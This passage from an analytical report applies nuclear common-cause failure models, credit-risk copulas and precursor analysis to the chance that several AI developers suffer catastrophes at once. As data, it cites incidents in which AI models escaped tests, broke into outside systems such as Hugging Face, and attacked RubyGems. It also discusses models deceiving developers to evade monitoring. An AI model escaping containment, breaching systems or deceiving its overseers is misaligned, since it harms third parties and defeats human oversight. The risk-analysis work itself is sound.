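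They call choosing all these numbers "highly judgemental", and recommend the method mainly for rough assessments of a portfolio about which little is known. For example, an analyst could use it to compare scenarios before any data exist.

### Recording doubt about a shared cause

All these models require data on which failures shared a cause, but investigators often disagree about this. Nuclear analysts record this uncertainty in an impact vector, which lists the number of events of each size, weighted by the probability of each explanation.

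Suppose two developers each have a failure in the same month, and an analyst gives a 70% probability to one shared cause and 30% to two separate ones. With a shared cause, the record contains no single events and one double event, written (0, 1). With separate causes it contains two single events, written (2, 0). The weighted average is

0.7 × (0, 1) + 0.3 × (2, 0) = (0.6, 0.7)

The analyst then adds 0.6 single events and 0.7 double events to the totals. These still represent two failures, since 0.6 + 2 × 0.7 = 2.

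Ma, Atwood and Schroeder (2021), in *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors*, describe how the American nuclear industry identifies failures with a shared cause. Analysts consider how badly each part failed, how close together the failures were and how strong the evidence is for a shared cause. Two analysts review each event, a risk specialist checks the results for consistency, and outside experts do a final review. Identifying and describing these events still depends on engineering judgement.

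Timing needs special care with AI because a dormant fault can easily take months to cause a failure. The break-ins during Irregular's tests happened between January and July, so an analyst who gave low weight to failures months apart would treat them as mostly separate, even if they shared a cause.

Analysts also have to adjust for group size, because an event that struck both pumps in a group of two might have struck two, three or four pumps in a group of four. The adjustment depends heavily on an assumed mapping factor. The recommended maximum for this factor fell from 0.85 to 0.50 in 2003, after a review found the old value very conservative. Applying the Irregular case to an industry with more developers would require a similar adjustment.

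### A beta factor for the 2026 incidents

The 2026 incidents provide enough data for a rough calculation, but not for a reliable estimate. Irregular's error affected four developers, and AISI's test affected two. The escape that led to the Hugging Face break-in and the escape of Moonshot's model each affected one. Counting each developer once per cause gives eight failures. Six came from shared causes, so the beta factor is 6/8, or 0.75.

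This count omits the attack on RubyGems and the takeover of a German wiki, both by OpenAI's agents, because it is unclear whether they are one case or two. The table shows how this and other decisions change the result.

| Way of counting | Failures | From shared causes | Beta factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four causes | 8 | 6 | 0.75 |
| Irregular's four developers as separate causes | 8 | 2 | 0.25 |
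| Four causes plus RubyGems | 9 | 6 | 0.67 |
| Four causes plus RubyGems and the wiki as separate cases | 10 | 6 | 0.60 |
| Four causes, but only break-ins to outside systems | 5 | 4 | 0.80 |

The estimate changes most depending on whether Irregular made one mistake or had a separate misunderstanding with each customer. An analyst can use an impact vector to weight both possibilities. Since Irregular describes the breaches as one issue, the analyst might give 80% probability to a single cause and 20% to four separate ones. The Irregular cases then contribute 0.8 events of size four and 0.8 single events (20% of four), and the beta factor is 0.65.

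Chance adds more uncertainty than any of these decisions. The eight failures had only four causes, so they don't count as eight independent observations. Two of the four causes were shared, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 93% for the long-run share of causes that strike more than one developer. If shared causes strike three developers on average, as these two did, that interval corresponds to a beta factor between 0.18 and 0.98. The real uncertainty is larger, because the average of three also comes from only two events.

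A Bayesian analysis would give a narrower range, but mostly because of the prior. Suppose the prior is equivalent to having seen one event of each size, from one developer to four. It implies a beta factor of 0.9 before any data, even though it counts each size equally, and adding the four causes from 2026 lowers the beta factor only to 0.83. If the prior is instead equivalent to 100 events with the same sizes as the diesel generator failures, the same four causes raise the beta factor from 0.03 to 0.09.

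There are also good reasons not to apply any of these figures to catastrophes. The incidents happened mostly in security tests with the usual safeguards switched off. A catastrophe might begin with a stolen model or a product used by millions of people, where developers may share more or fewer causes of failure than in testing. Irregular has also cut off internet access for the models it tests, so even future testing failures may have a different beta factor.

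The estimate is probably too high because of how the incidents came to light. Finding Irregular's error at one developer led to its discovery at the others, but nobody had a similar reason to search for faults confined to one company. An unusually large shared event also gave analysts a reason to study 2026, and a year without one would have attracted less attention and produced a lower figure.

If the interval from 0.18 to 0.98 did apply to catastrophes despite all this, and every shared catastrophe struck all five developers, then four years without a catastrophe would put the upper bound on the rate of common shocks between 0.03 and 0.68 a year. Without any information about sharing, the bound was 0.75.

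### Comparison with nuclear power

The latest American nuclear estimates are far lower than the beta factor of 0.75 for the AI incidents. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 1.07% of the events in which motor-driven pumps fail to start affect both pumps in a pair, which corresponds to a beta factor of about 0.02.

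Much of the gap may come from what each industry counts as a failure. The nuclear databases include ordinary failures of single pumps and generators, while the public record for AI is mainly incidents that somebody found alarming. The AI list has six shared failures and two idiosyncratic ones. It would need about 175 idiosyncratic failures to match the diesel generators' beta factor of 0.033. Hidden incidents could make up some of the difference. But Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found no other break-ins as serious as the four it already knew about, so hidden incidents of that severity probably don't make up all of it.

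Separate reactors at the same site are a closer comparison to separate AI developers than two pumps in one system are. NRC staff reviewed 341 shared failures from 1989 to 2021 and found only ten that struck similar equipment at more than one reactor. They concluded that causes of failure are usually shared less strongly between reactors than within one. Until they have better figures, they multiply the ordinary alpha factors for two or more units by 0.1, which reduces the probability that all four generators in one example fail together from 0.000046 to 0.0000046.

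Six of the ten exceptions involved strainers, which filter the water that a plant draws from a river or the sea. Ice or a mass of marine life can block the strainers at every reactor on the site, no matter who maintains them. Similarly, being managed separately may do little to protect AI developers from harmful material planted in the public text they all train on.

NRC staff also had to infer the ten cases by comparing dates, because the database records events one reactor at a time. They acknowledge that this method could miss a shared cause that produced only one failure at each reactor. Incident reports that each AI developer files separately would have the same gap unless someone compared them.

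Better safety has made even the nuclear figures harder to update, because there are fewer failures to count. Ma and colleagues report that shared failures fell from 32.8 a year in 1997–2001 to 3.3 a year in 2017–2020. They planned another update in 2026, using data from 2011 to 2025, and warn that they may eventually need a new method if events are too scarce. The estimates' starting values, used before adding data for each particular failure, also vary by equipment. They are two to three times higher for strainers than for equipment in general, and 40% to 70% lower for pumps and generators.

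### Separate factors for each cause

Sorting failures by cause should help show which past events are relevant to a new one. The causal alpha factor method calculates separate alpha factors for five groups of causes: component, design, environment, human and other. For the pumps that fail to start, Ma and colleagues give 0.0347 for environmental causes and 0.0152 for design, against 0.0107 overall. A regulator who knows that bad weather disabled one pump can use the environmental figure to judge the danger to the other.

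Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026), in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, find serious problems with the method's data. The database allows only one cause per failure, and analysts usually enter the most immediate one. In one example, humidity from a steam leak disables a pump because maintenance workers had failed to seal a cabinet, so recording humidity as the cause hides the human error. Some events are also coded inconsistently, with one cause in the record of the shared failure and another in the records of the individual failures.

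Unknown causes account for about 438 independent failures but only two shared ones, which makes them look unlikely to spread. Wishart and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how analysts code events, possibly because analysts investigate shared failures more thoroughly. Records of AI incidents may be biased in the same way, since a fault at four developers attracts more investigators than a fault at one.

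Dividing the data by cause also leaves very few events in each group, so the prior often dominates the result. About a quarter of the estimates have an error factor above 20, meaning that the 95th percentile is more than 20 times the median, and 5% have an error factor above 10,000. Wishart and colleagues recommend treating any estimate with an error factor above 20 as undetermined and using another approach, such as expert judgement. Ma and colleagues, for now, also prefer estimates that separate the data by type of equipment rather than by cause.

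Engineers can often avoid these ratios when they know how a failure would spread. Wishart and colleagues suggest modelling extreme weather as an event with its own probability and its own effects on equipment, because it doesn't strike parts at random. An analyst of AI risk could model a break-in at a major cloud provider the same way, by estimating how often intruders take over its management systems and which developers' models they could reach. The beta and alpha factors would then cover only the connections that nobody has identified.

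## Models of shared hidden conditions

Shock models suit causes that occur as events, such as a break-in at a cloud provider. A shared condition such as competitive pressure doesn't begin at a particular moment, and it can raise every developer's risk for years without anyone recording it. Banks have the same problem when a weak economy makes many borrowers more likely to default (fail to repay), and most models of hidden conditions come from banking.

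The Fréchet bounds hold whatever the failures have in common. The chance of at least one failure can't be lower than the largest individual chance or higher than the sum of all of them. The chance that all the developers fail can't be higher than the smallest individual chance. For five developers at 1% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe is between 1% and 5%, and the chance of all five is between zero and 1%, as given in the first section.

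The bounds also apply when developers' risks are unequal. If one developer has a 3% chance of a catastrophe and the other four have 0.5% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe is between 3% and 5%, and the chance of all five is at most 0.5%. Making a single developer much safer therefore lowers the maximum chance that all five fail, whatever causes of failure they share. A model of dependence gives a single value for each chance within these limits, and different models can give very different values.

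### One hidden factor

The standard model in banking goes back to work by Oldrich Vasicek in 1987, and the international bank rules known as Basel II use it to set capital requirements. Applied to AI, it gives each developer a score for the year:

score = √ρ × S + √(1 − ρ) × ε

S is the hidden condition, which all developers share, and ε is the developer's own luck. Both follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The developer has a catastrophe if its score falls below a threshold, which the analyst sets so that this happens with probability p. For p = 1%, the threshold is −2.33.

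*Posterior-Based Estimation and Benchmark-Based Validation of Probability of Default in Low Default* (Komarovaitė, 2026) derives the score from the yearly return on a borrower's assets. The correlation ρ is the fraction of the variance in returns that comes from the economy. For AI developers, it would be the fraction of the variance in their scores that comes from the hidden condition.

Once S is known, the developers are independent, and each fails with probability

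Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ × S) / √(1 − ρ))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With p at 1% and ρ at 0.5, each developer's chance of catastrophe is only 0.05% in a typical year (S = 0). In a year so bad that only one in 100 is worse (S = −2.33), it is 17%. The average over all possible years is still 1%. Averaging the joint probabilities over S in the same way gives the table below.

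| Correlation ρ | At least one of five fails | Two or more fail | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.2 | 4.7% | 0.3% | 1 in 2.1 million |
| 0.5 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 1 in 13,000 |
| 0.8 | 2.8% | 1.2% | 1 in 820 |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1 in 100 |

A correlation of 0.2 barely changes the chance of at least one catastrophe, but it makes a failure of all five nearly 5,000 times as likely.

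The choice of model matters as much as the correlation. In the first section's example, a common fault caused a tenth of each developer's risk. The probability that two given developers both fail is then 0.11%, slightly less than the 0.13% in the factor model with ρ at 0.5. But the probability that all five fail is 0.1%, about 13 times as high as in the factor model, because a common fault makes all five fail if it occurs, while a bad year only makes each failure more likely.

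An analyst who knew the exact chance for every pair would therefore still not know the chance for all five. In *Severe loss probabilities in portfolio credit risk models*, Babbs and Johnson (1999) calculated how much the chance of many defaults can vary when the chances for single loans and pairs are fixed. They took 1,000 loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and set the same correlation between the defaults of any two. Three types of commercial model gave a 3.3% or 3.4% chance of 200 or more defaults, but the same inputs were consistent with any chance from zero to 14.1%. The models gave similar results because they made similar assumptions about the shape of the distribution.

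The same reasoning works for five developers. If each has a 1% chance of failure and each pair has a 0.13% chance of failing together, the chance of at least one catastrophe must be between 3.7% and 4.5%. Without the pair probability, the range would be 1% to 5%. The chance that all five fail together could still be anything from zero to 0.13%.

### Loan portfolios without defaults

Banks must estimate default probabilities even for groups of borrowers that have never defaulted, such as governments or other banks. *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* (Pluto and Tasche, 2005) proposed a method that combines upper confidence bounds with the bank's own ranking of its borrowers.

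Their example has 800 borrowers in three grades: 100 in A (the safest), 400 in B and 300 in C. None defaulted during the year. If the ranking is correct, A can't be riskier than B or C, so the most pessimistic possibility for A is that all three grades are equally risky. The bank can then use all 800 borrowers as evidence about A. For C, the most pessimistic possibility is that A and B carry no risk, so only C's 300 borrowers count as evidence. The table gives the upper 95% bounds on the yearly chance of default.

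| Grade | Borrowers counted | Independent | Correlation 0.12 | Correlation 0.12, five years without defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 0.37% | 1.31% | 0.16% |
| B | 700 | 0.43% | 1.45% | 0.18% |
| C | 300 | 0.99% | 2.78% | 0.37% |

The correlation of 0.12 is the lowest that Basel II uses for companies, yet it raises the bound for grade A to three and a half times its independent value. The bound rises sixfold at 99.9% confidence, but only from 0.09% to 0.15% at 50% confidence. A year without defaults may have been a good year for all companies, and an analyst who wants high confidence has to allow for an unusually good one.

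Extra years lower the bound more than extra borrowers do. Five years without defaults cut the bound for A to about an eighth, because the hidden condition partly changes each year. (In this version, its correlation from one year to the next is 0.3.) If all 4,000 borrower-years were independent, the bound would be even lower, at 0.07%.

The bound depends heavily on the confidence level, and Pluto and Tasche do not settle which level is right. *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (Tasche, 2011) avoids the choice by starting from a prior and reporting the posterior mean. With one default among 1,000 independent borrowers and a prior that treats all default probabilities as equally likely, the estimate is 0.2%. A more pessimistic prior gives almost the same figure.

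The correlation affects the estimate much more than the prior does. The estimate rises to 1.7% with a correlation of 0.18, and to 2.7% with 0.24. Both correlations come from the Basel II range, and Tasche sees no convincing reason to consider them more appropriate than other values.

Estimating the correlation from the same record can make the estimate of the default rate worse. Tasche imagines 125 borrowers in each of eight years, with a single default in the last year. The best-fitting correlation is zero, since one default can't cluster with anything. If the bank uses zero, its estimate of the default rate falls back to 0.2%, compared with 0.59% if it uses a correlation of 0.18 and a hidden condition that persists from year to year.

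Gordy and Heitfield (2010), in *Small-Sample Estimation of Models of Portfolio Credit Risk*, found that the most common estimation methods have large biases at realistic sample sizes. They had found earlier that estimates of correlation tend to be too low. Forcing different credit grades to share some parameters reduces the bias, but the bank must assume that the grades are alike in those respects.

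Long records contain information about correlation. Tasche also analysed 21 years of data on borrowers that the rating agency Moody's had classed as relatively safe. There were 54 defaults in 53,630 borrower-years. Three years (2002, 2008 and 2009) accounted for 39 of them, and eleven years had none. The best-fitting correlation was 0.24. An analyst with data only from 1992 to 1997 could not have estimated this correlation, because there were no defaults in those six years.

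### AI developers in place of borrowers

To apply these methods to AI, an analyst would treat each developer as a borrower, a catastrophe as a default, and a group of developers with similar safeguards as a grade. The unit of time would still be a year, though a new model released halfway through could make the first six months poor evidence about the rest.

Suppose five developers have each operated for four years without a catastrophe, and everyone agrees on their order from safest to most dangerous. If failures are independent, the upper bound on the safest developer's chance of catastrophe uses all 20 developer-years and is 14% per year (equivalent to the rate of 0.15 from the simple zero-event bound). The most dangerous developer's bound uses only its own four years and is 53%. The ranking would be hard to defend, since no developer has had a catastrophe that could confirm it.

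Adding a hidden condition with a correlation of 0.5 raises the safest developer's bound from 14% to 22% if the condition changes completely every year, and to 49% if it stays the same for all four years. In the second case, the four-year record is compatible with almost any level of danger, because the whole industry may have spent those years under favourable conditions.

Among 800 borrowers, a single bad year can cause enough defaults to be recognizable. If five AI developers each had a 17% chance of catastrophe in an equally bad year, there would still be about a 40% chance of seeing no catastrophe. Regulators can also use banks' decades of data on other borrowers to choose a range for the correlation between borrowers. Nobody has an equivalent range for AI developers, and a single correlation would be crude because some pairs of developers have far more in common than others.

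Komarovaitė uses the banking methods mainly to check estimates that banks produce in other ways, and flags a bank's estimate if it looks too low compared with the bound. With only five developers, this check is weak. If one developer estimated its own risk at 0.01% a year and another at 5%, both estimates would be far below a bound of 22%, and we could not tell from the record which was closer to the truth.

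### Tail dependence

A copula is a rule for combining separate probabilities into a joint distribution without changing them. The one-factor model uses a Gaussian copula, which is based on the normal distribution. A common alternative, the t copula, starts with the same scores but divides every developer's score by one shared random number. When that number is small, it stretches all the scores, so extreme results become more likely for everyone at once. A setting called the degrees of freedom controls how much the number varies, and lower values make large stretches more common.

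The next table compares the two for five developers, each with a 1% chance of catastrophe. Both use a correlation of 0.5 between the scores, and the t copula has four degrees of freedom.

| | Gaussian copula | t copula |
|---|---|---|
| At least one fails | 4.0% | 3.2% |
| Two or more fail | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| All five fail | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 1,700 |

The t copula makes it nearly eight times as likely that all five developers fail. The difference comes from tail dependence, the tendency of extreme outcomes to occur together. An analyst can measure it by calculating how likely a second developer is to have an event in a year when the first has one, and seeing how that probability changes as the event becomes rarer.

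| Each developer's yearly chance of the event | Second developer's chance, Gaussian | Second developer's chance, t |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | 38% |
| 1% | 13% | 29% |
| 0.01% | 2% | 26% |

The two copulas nearly agree for common events. As events become rarer, the chance that the second developer has one in a year when the first does falls towards zero under the Gaussian copula, but levels off at about 25% under the t copula. The Gaussian copula therefore treats the worst catastrophes as almost independent, even for developers whose minor incidents often coincide, while the t copula keeps them dependent. Even with a correlation of zero, this t copula gives the second developer about a 7.6% chance of one of the most extreme events in a year when the first has one.

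The choice of copula matters more at higher thresholds of harm, where there is less data to base it on. The probability of four years without a catastrophe is 85% under the Gaussian copula above and 88% under the t copula, so such a record favours the t copula by only 1.04 to 1. Even if the t copula were correct and the analyst knew the correlation and each developer's risk exactly, it would take about 640 years of records on average to favour the t copula by 20 to 1.

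Gomes (2026), in *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product*, faces this problem with AI subscriptions. He suggests using copulas to model shocks that would raise an AI provider's costs across many customers at once, such as a decline in a model's quality that makes every task use more computing. But he notes that there are no past loss data for fitting the tail dependence, and proposes cloud outages, attacks on software suppliers and faulty model releases as substitutes. Those events are mostly mild and fairly common, so they fall near the top row of the table, where the two copulas look alike.

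Hamerle and Rösch found in *Misspecified copulas in credit risk models* that using the wrong copula can bias the estimated parameters and still produce an adequate forecast of losses. One likely reason is that the analyst fits the parameters to actual defaults, so their bias partly offsets the error in the copula's shape. An analyst of AI risk with no catastrophes to fit can't count on this offset.

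### Hidden factors in corporate defaults

An analyst who measured every relevant factor would have no hidden ones to model, but research on American companies suggests that this is hard even with good data. *Common Failings* (Das, Duffie and colleagues, 2007) found that visible factors could not explain all the clustering of corporate defaults between 1979 and 2004. Either a hidden factor or contagion could have caused the rest.

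*Frailty Correlated Default* (Duffie, Eckner and colleagues, 2009) then estimated the hidden factor. "Frailty" is the statistical term for an unobserved influence on the risk of an event. The study used records of 2,793 companies and 496 defaults. Even after accounting for each company's debts and share price, interest rates and the stock market, defaults were persistently higher than expected from 1986 to 1991 and lower than expected in the mid-1990s. The hidden factor multiplied the average default rate by about two or more between its lowest and highest points.

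To see how much this mattered, Duffie and colleagues compared three models of how many of the 1,813 companies active in January 1998 might default over the next five years. Each company's individual risk was the same in all three models.

| Hidden influences on the companies | Defaults exceeded with 5% probability | Defaults exceeded with 1% probability |
|---|---|---|
| Separate for each company | 144 | 150 |
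| Same level in 1998, separate changes afterwards | 180 | 204 |
| Shared throughout | 216 | 265 |

In fact, 195 companies defaulted. This would have been practically impossible if the influences on each company were separate, but with a shared factor it was a bad but not extraordinary outcome. The middle row shows that a shared condition matters even if nobody expects it to change, because uncertainty about its present level already links the companies' risks.

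Including the hidden factor barely improved predictions of which companies would default. For AI, this suggests that testing each developer more accurately could improve estimates of the per-developer rates but leave the joint rate almost as uncertain as before.

Duffie and colleagues could not determine how quickly the hidden factor fades, even with 25 years of data, and they didn't try to estimate a separate factor for each industry. Allowing for uncertainty about the factor's behaviour raised the 1% figure from 265 defaults to 275.

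American mortgages provide a costly example of an omitted factor. Lenders and brokers had often documented borrowers' finances badly, and most models left out the possibility that the documents were wrong in the same direction for many borrowers. Duffie and colleagues wrote that reported losses had reached about $800 billion. Luo, Tang and Wang (2009), in *A Little Knowledge Is A Dangerous Thing*, used the frailty model to simulate the pools of debt that investors had bought with top credit ratings. They attributed part of the pools' mispricing to badly specified models and part to short data histories. The AI equivalent would be a popular safety test that misses the same danger in every developer's models, so that each developer's results, and the average across developers, would look reassuring.

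### Contagion

In contagion models, one failure can raise the risk of another. Duffie and colleagues give the example of the car-parts maker Delphi, whose bankruptcy in 2005 threatened its customer General Motors. Their model can't represent such effects because it treats companies' failures as independent once the visible and hidden conditions are known.

Suppose each of five AI developers has a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe from its own causes, and each such catastrophe gives every other developer a 10% chance of having one as a result. This contagion leaves the chance of at least one catastrophe at 4.9%, since it can't start without a first failure. It raises the expected number of developers failing from 0.05 to about 0.07, even without counting further rounds. A shared hidden condition that leaves each developer's average risk at 1% instead keeps the expected number at 0.05 and lowers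 the chance of at least one catastrophe.

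## Near misses, incident reports and other industries' accidents

Shock models and factor models lack data because nobody has recorded an AI catastrophe. Near misses are more common, and older industries have had disasters. Analysts can learn from both, but they have to make assumptions about how often near misses turn into catastrophes and how closely AI resembles other industries.

### From near misses to catastrophes

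A precursor is a near miss that would have become a catastrophe if further safeguards had failed. Precursor analysis splits the catastrophe rate into two factors:

catastrophe rate = precursor rate × chance that a precursor escalates

Suppose the AI industry has four precursors a year, and experts put the chance that a precursor escalates into a catastrophe between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The catastrophe rate is then between 0.0004 and 0.04 a year, or one every 25 to 2,500 years.

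Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the escalation chance. If the analyst counted 16 precursors in four years, the 95% confidence interval for the precursor rate is 2.3 to 6.5 a year. The upper end of that range is less than three times the lower end, compared with 100 times for the escalation chance. If both ranges are 95% intervals on a logarithmic scale, the escalation chance accounts for about 95% of the combined variance. Learning the exact precursor rate would narrow the range for the catastrophe rate only from a factor of about 112 to 100.

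Observing harmless precursors doesn't help much either. With no escalations in 16 precursors, the upper 95% bound on the chance of escalation is 17%, far above the experts' highest figure. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 299 harmless precursors, or about 75 years at four a year.

Both factors must also apply to the same kind of event. An analyst who counts 40 minor faults a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of escalating, gets the same catastrophe rate as one who counts four serious near misses a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance. Multiplying the 40 faults by the 1 in 1,000 chance would overstate the rate tenfold.

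Developers can have the same safeguards against escalation, as well as the same causes of near misses. Suppose one testing error produces a near miss at each of four developers, as happened in 2026, and each near miss has a 1% chance of escalating into a catastrophe. If the remaining safeguards fail independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 3.9%, and the chance of four catastrophes is one in 100 million. If all four developers rely on the same last safeguard, such as one company's intrusion-detection software, both chances are 1%.

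Harmless precursors are also weaker evidence when they share a safeguard. If the same software stopped all four near misses, they amount to roughly one test of that software. If sixteen precursors came in four such groups, the upper bound on the chance of escalation would be 53% instead of 17%.

### The American nuclear precursor programme

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, runs a programme that estimates how close reported failures came to damaging a reactor's core. According to *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, staff screen every event report that plants submit and, for the potentially serious ones, calculate the chance that the event would have led to core damage, usually with a computer model of that plant. An event generally counts as a precursor if this chance is at least one in a million, an important precursor if it is at least one in 10,000, and a significant precursor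 if it is at least one in 1,000.

Nuclear plants submitted 165 reports in 2024, according to *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025). Staff screened out 141 and analysed the other 24, nine of which were precursors. A tenth precursor came from an inspection finding about a generator failure on which the plant had filed no report. Even an industry with mandatory reporting therefore needs inspectors to find some of its near misses.

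From 2015 to 2024 the programme found 74 precursors, the fewest in any ten-year period since it began. Two of them, both losses of outside electricity, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. Each of those two carried about 67 times as much risk as the average for the other 72, so a count of precursors is a poor measure of risk.

To estimate a catastrophe rate from such a list, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, add up the escalation chances and divide by the exposure:

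catastrophe rate = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / E

where p₁ is the escalation chance of the first precursor, and so on, and E is the number of reactor-years. Suppose five AI developers have four precursors in one year, with escalation chances of 1 in 10,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The sum is 0.0112, which makes 0.0022 catastrophes per developer-year. The most serious precursor contributes 89% of this. If its developer kept it secret, the estimate would be about nine times too low.

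The NRC counts precursors by reactor, so one fault can appear twice. A failed emergency generator at the Susquehanna plant in 2024 counts as a precursor at both of the plant's reactors. A generator failure at Sequoyah in 2023 also counts twice, with an escalation chance of 1 in 100,000 at one reactor and 1 in 200,000 at the other. This method is right for a rate per reactor, but an analyst who wants to know how often faults arise has to count each pair as one.

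The accuracy of the escalation chances depends on the models used to estimate them. Wheatley and colleagues report that the NRC's models missed 30% of American precursors between 2000 and 2010. Such models are also extremely detailed. The one for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland contains 21,730 basic events, such as part failures and human errors, and has more than 10,000 pages of documentation. AI analysts have no similar models, so they would estimate escalation chances mostly by judgement. *A Bayesian Escalation Model to Predict Nuclear Accidents and Risk* also starts from engineers' judgement about core melts, then updates it as incidents occur, treating the worst accidents as lesser incidents that escalated at random.

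Severity ratings can't replace these calculations, because they mostly measure the harm that occurred. In 2011 the tsunami that wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant also flooded Fukushima Daini, about 10 kilometres away. Daini avoided an accident thanks to skilled management and one surviving outside power line. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) point out in *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* that the official scale, which runs from 0 to 7, rates a near miss at 3 at most. Each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below, so they argue that a near miss with a 10% chance of becoming a level 7 accident should be rated 6. The AI severity ratings described in the first section have the same weakness if they give a low score to a catastrophe that luck prevented.

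### What AI incident databases count

The public record for AI consists mostly of incident databases. According to an Allianz Commercial report covered by IT-Online, the MIT AI Risk Initiative counted 179 incidents in 2023, 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025. The count therefore grew by 72% in 2024 and 48% in 2025.

Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* describes a 2026 study by Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen, who compared four databases of AI incidents and lawsuits. Yearly growth across the databases ranged from 29.7% to 62.2%. Over five years, the count would grow 3.7-fold at the lower rate and 11-fold at the higher one. Eling warned that the growth partly reflects changes in reporting, wider use of AI and changes in what the databases cover.

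The number of recorded incidents depends on three things:

recorded incidents = amount of AI use × incidents per unit of use × share of incidents recorded

Suppose AI use grew by 30% in 2025 and the share of incidents recorded grew by 14%. Together these would explain the whole 48% rise in the MIT count, and AI would have been no more dangerous per unit of use. If the recorded share had fallen instead, actual incidents would have grown faster than the count. An analyst needs separate data on use and reporting to tell which happened.

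The databases also consist largely of incidents that have little to do with catastrophes. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that misinformation incidents were the most common. A wave of fake videos could double the total without changing the chance of a disastrous cyberattack. Allianz says companies may record AI losses under older categories such as cyber, product liability or crime, so AI databases may miss them.

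Comparisons within a database have a related problem. In one of Eling's four sources, recorded incidents involved physical harm more than twice as often when the system had no human oversight as when it was fully supervised. This doesn't show how often unsupervised systems hurt people, because the database leaves out systems that worked without trouble.

An analyst using a database for precursor analysis would have to know which safeguards held in each incident and how close they came to failing. News reports rarely include this information. Developers often have it, so the analysis depends heavily on what they are required to report.

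### What developers must report

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents", which the three laws define identically. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that the definition has four categories, three of which require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to California's threshold for a catastrophe. A stolen model or a loss of control that injures nobody therefore isn't reportable under those three categories.

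The fourth category covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, but it doesn't have to cause harm.

Arnold and Llerena applied these conditions to the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test, and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it. It is unclear whether the models deceived anyone or just used every means available, and an increased risk of catastrophe is hard to show because the damage was limited. The break-ins during Irregular's tests would probably fall outside the definition too, since nobody reported an injury and the models had internet access by mistake.

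Most of the near misses in the 2026 record are therefore public because developers chose to disclose them or because someone else found them. When reporting laws do apply, they require little more than the date and a short summary, which isn't enough to estimate how likely a near miss was to escalate or to identify a shared cause. Reporting requirements may expand, since California's governor has proposed wider reporting, and Arnold and Llerena expected the European AI Office to start receiving information under the EU's AI Act.

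Reporting rules in other dangerous industries cover near misses. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes rules for AI modeled on those in nuclear power, aviation and high-risk biology. Before releasing an AI system, a developer would write a structured argument that the system doesn't threaten national security. Any event that weakened a claim in the argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours. This would produce reports of many more precursors than the state laws do. But the proposal covers only publicly released systems, so it would miss an escape by an unreleased model like one of those in the Hugging Face case.

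Wider reporting rules would also sharply increase the number of reports, even if nothing became more dangerous. An analyst would have to treat the years before and after the change as separate records, or estimate how many earlier incidents the new rules would have covered.

### Letting developers' records inform one another

Each developer has so few events that an analyst has to decide how much to use other developers' records when estimating its rate. A hierarchical model is a compromise between treating all developers as identical, which ignores real differences, and treating them separately, which wastes evidence. It gives each developer its own rate but assumes that all the rates come from one distribution, which the analyst estimates from every developer's data.

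If that distribution is a gamma distribution with parameters α and β, a developer with k events in E years has an estimated rate of

(α + k) / (β + E)

Suppose five developers have had 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0 near misses over four years, an average of 0.75 a year each. Matching a gamma distribution to the average and spread of these counts gives an α of 1.29 and a β of 1.71. The estimated rate is then 1.6 a year instead of 2 for the developer with eight near misses, and about 0.2 instead of zero for the developer with none. The model moves both estimates towards the average because some of the difference between the developers is probably luck.

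In this basic version, the developers' counts are independent once their rates are known. To represent conditions that affect everyone, such as a rush to release new models, the analyst can multiply all the rates by a shared yearly effect:

rate of developer i in year t = rᵢ × uₜ

where rᵢ is the developer's usual rate and uₜ is a random number, averaging 1, that is the same for all developers in a given year. If the standard deviation of uₜ is also 1 (a gamma distribution with both parameters equal to 1) and the usual rates add up to R, the chance of a year without a catastrophe is 1/(1 + R). Four clean years then bound R at 1.1 catastrophes a year, compared with 0.75 without the yearly effect. If the same value of uₜ persists for all four years, the bound rises to 4.75.

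A shared yearly effect creates only mild dependence between developers. If each of five developers has a usual failure rate of 0.01, the effect makes all five about 100 times as likely to fail in the same year as they would be if their failures were independent, but the chance is still only about one in 97 million. A common fault that accounts for a tenth of each developer's risk would raise that chance to one in 1,000. An analyst who pools the data and adds a yearly effect therefore still needs a separate term for common shocks.

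When every developer's count is zero, the data can't determine α and β. The best-fitting average rate is zero, and the record contains no information about how much developers differ. The table shows three priors, each with an average rate of 0.01 per developer-year, and what each would imply if developer A had had one catastrophe during the four years.

| Prior assumption | Chance of four clean years | Estimate for each developer after four clean years | Estimate for A after a catastrophe at A | Estimate for the others after a catastrophe at A |
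|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five have the same unknown rate (α = 1, β = 100) | 83% | 0.0083 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
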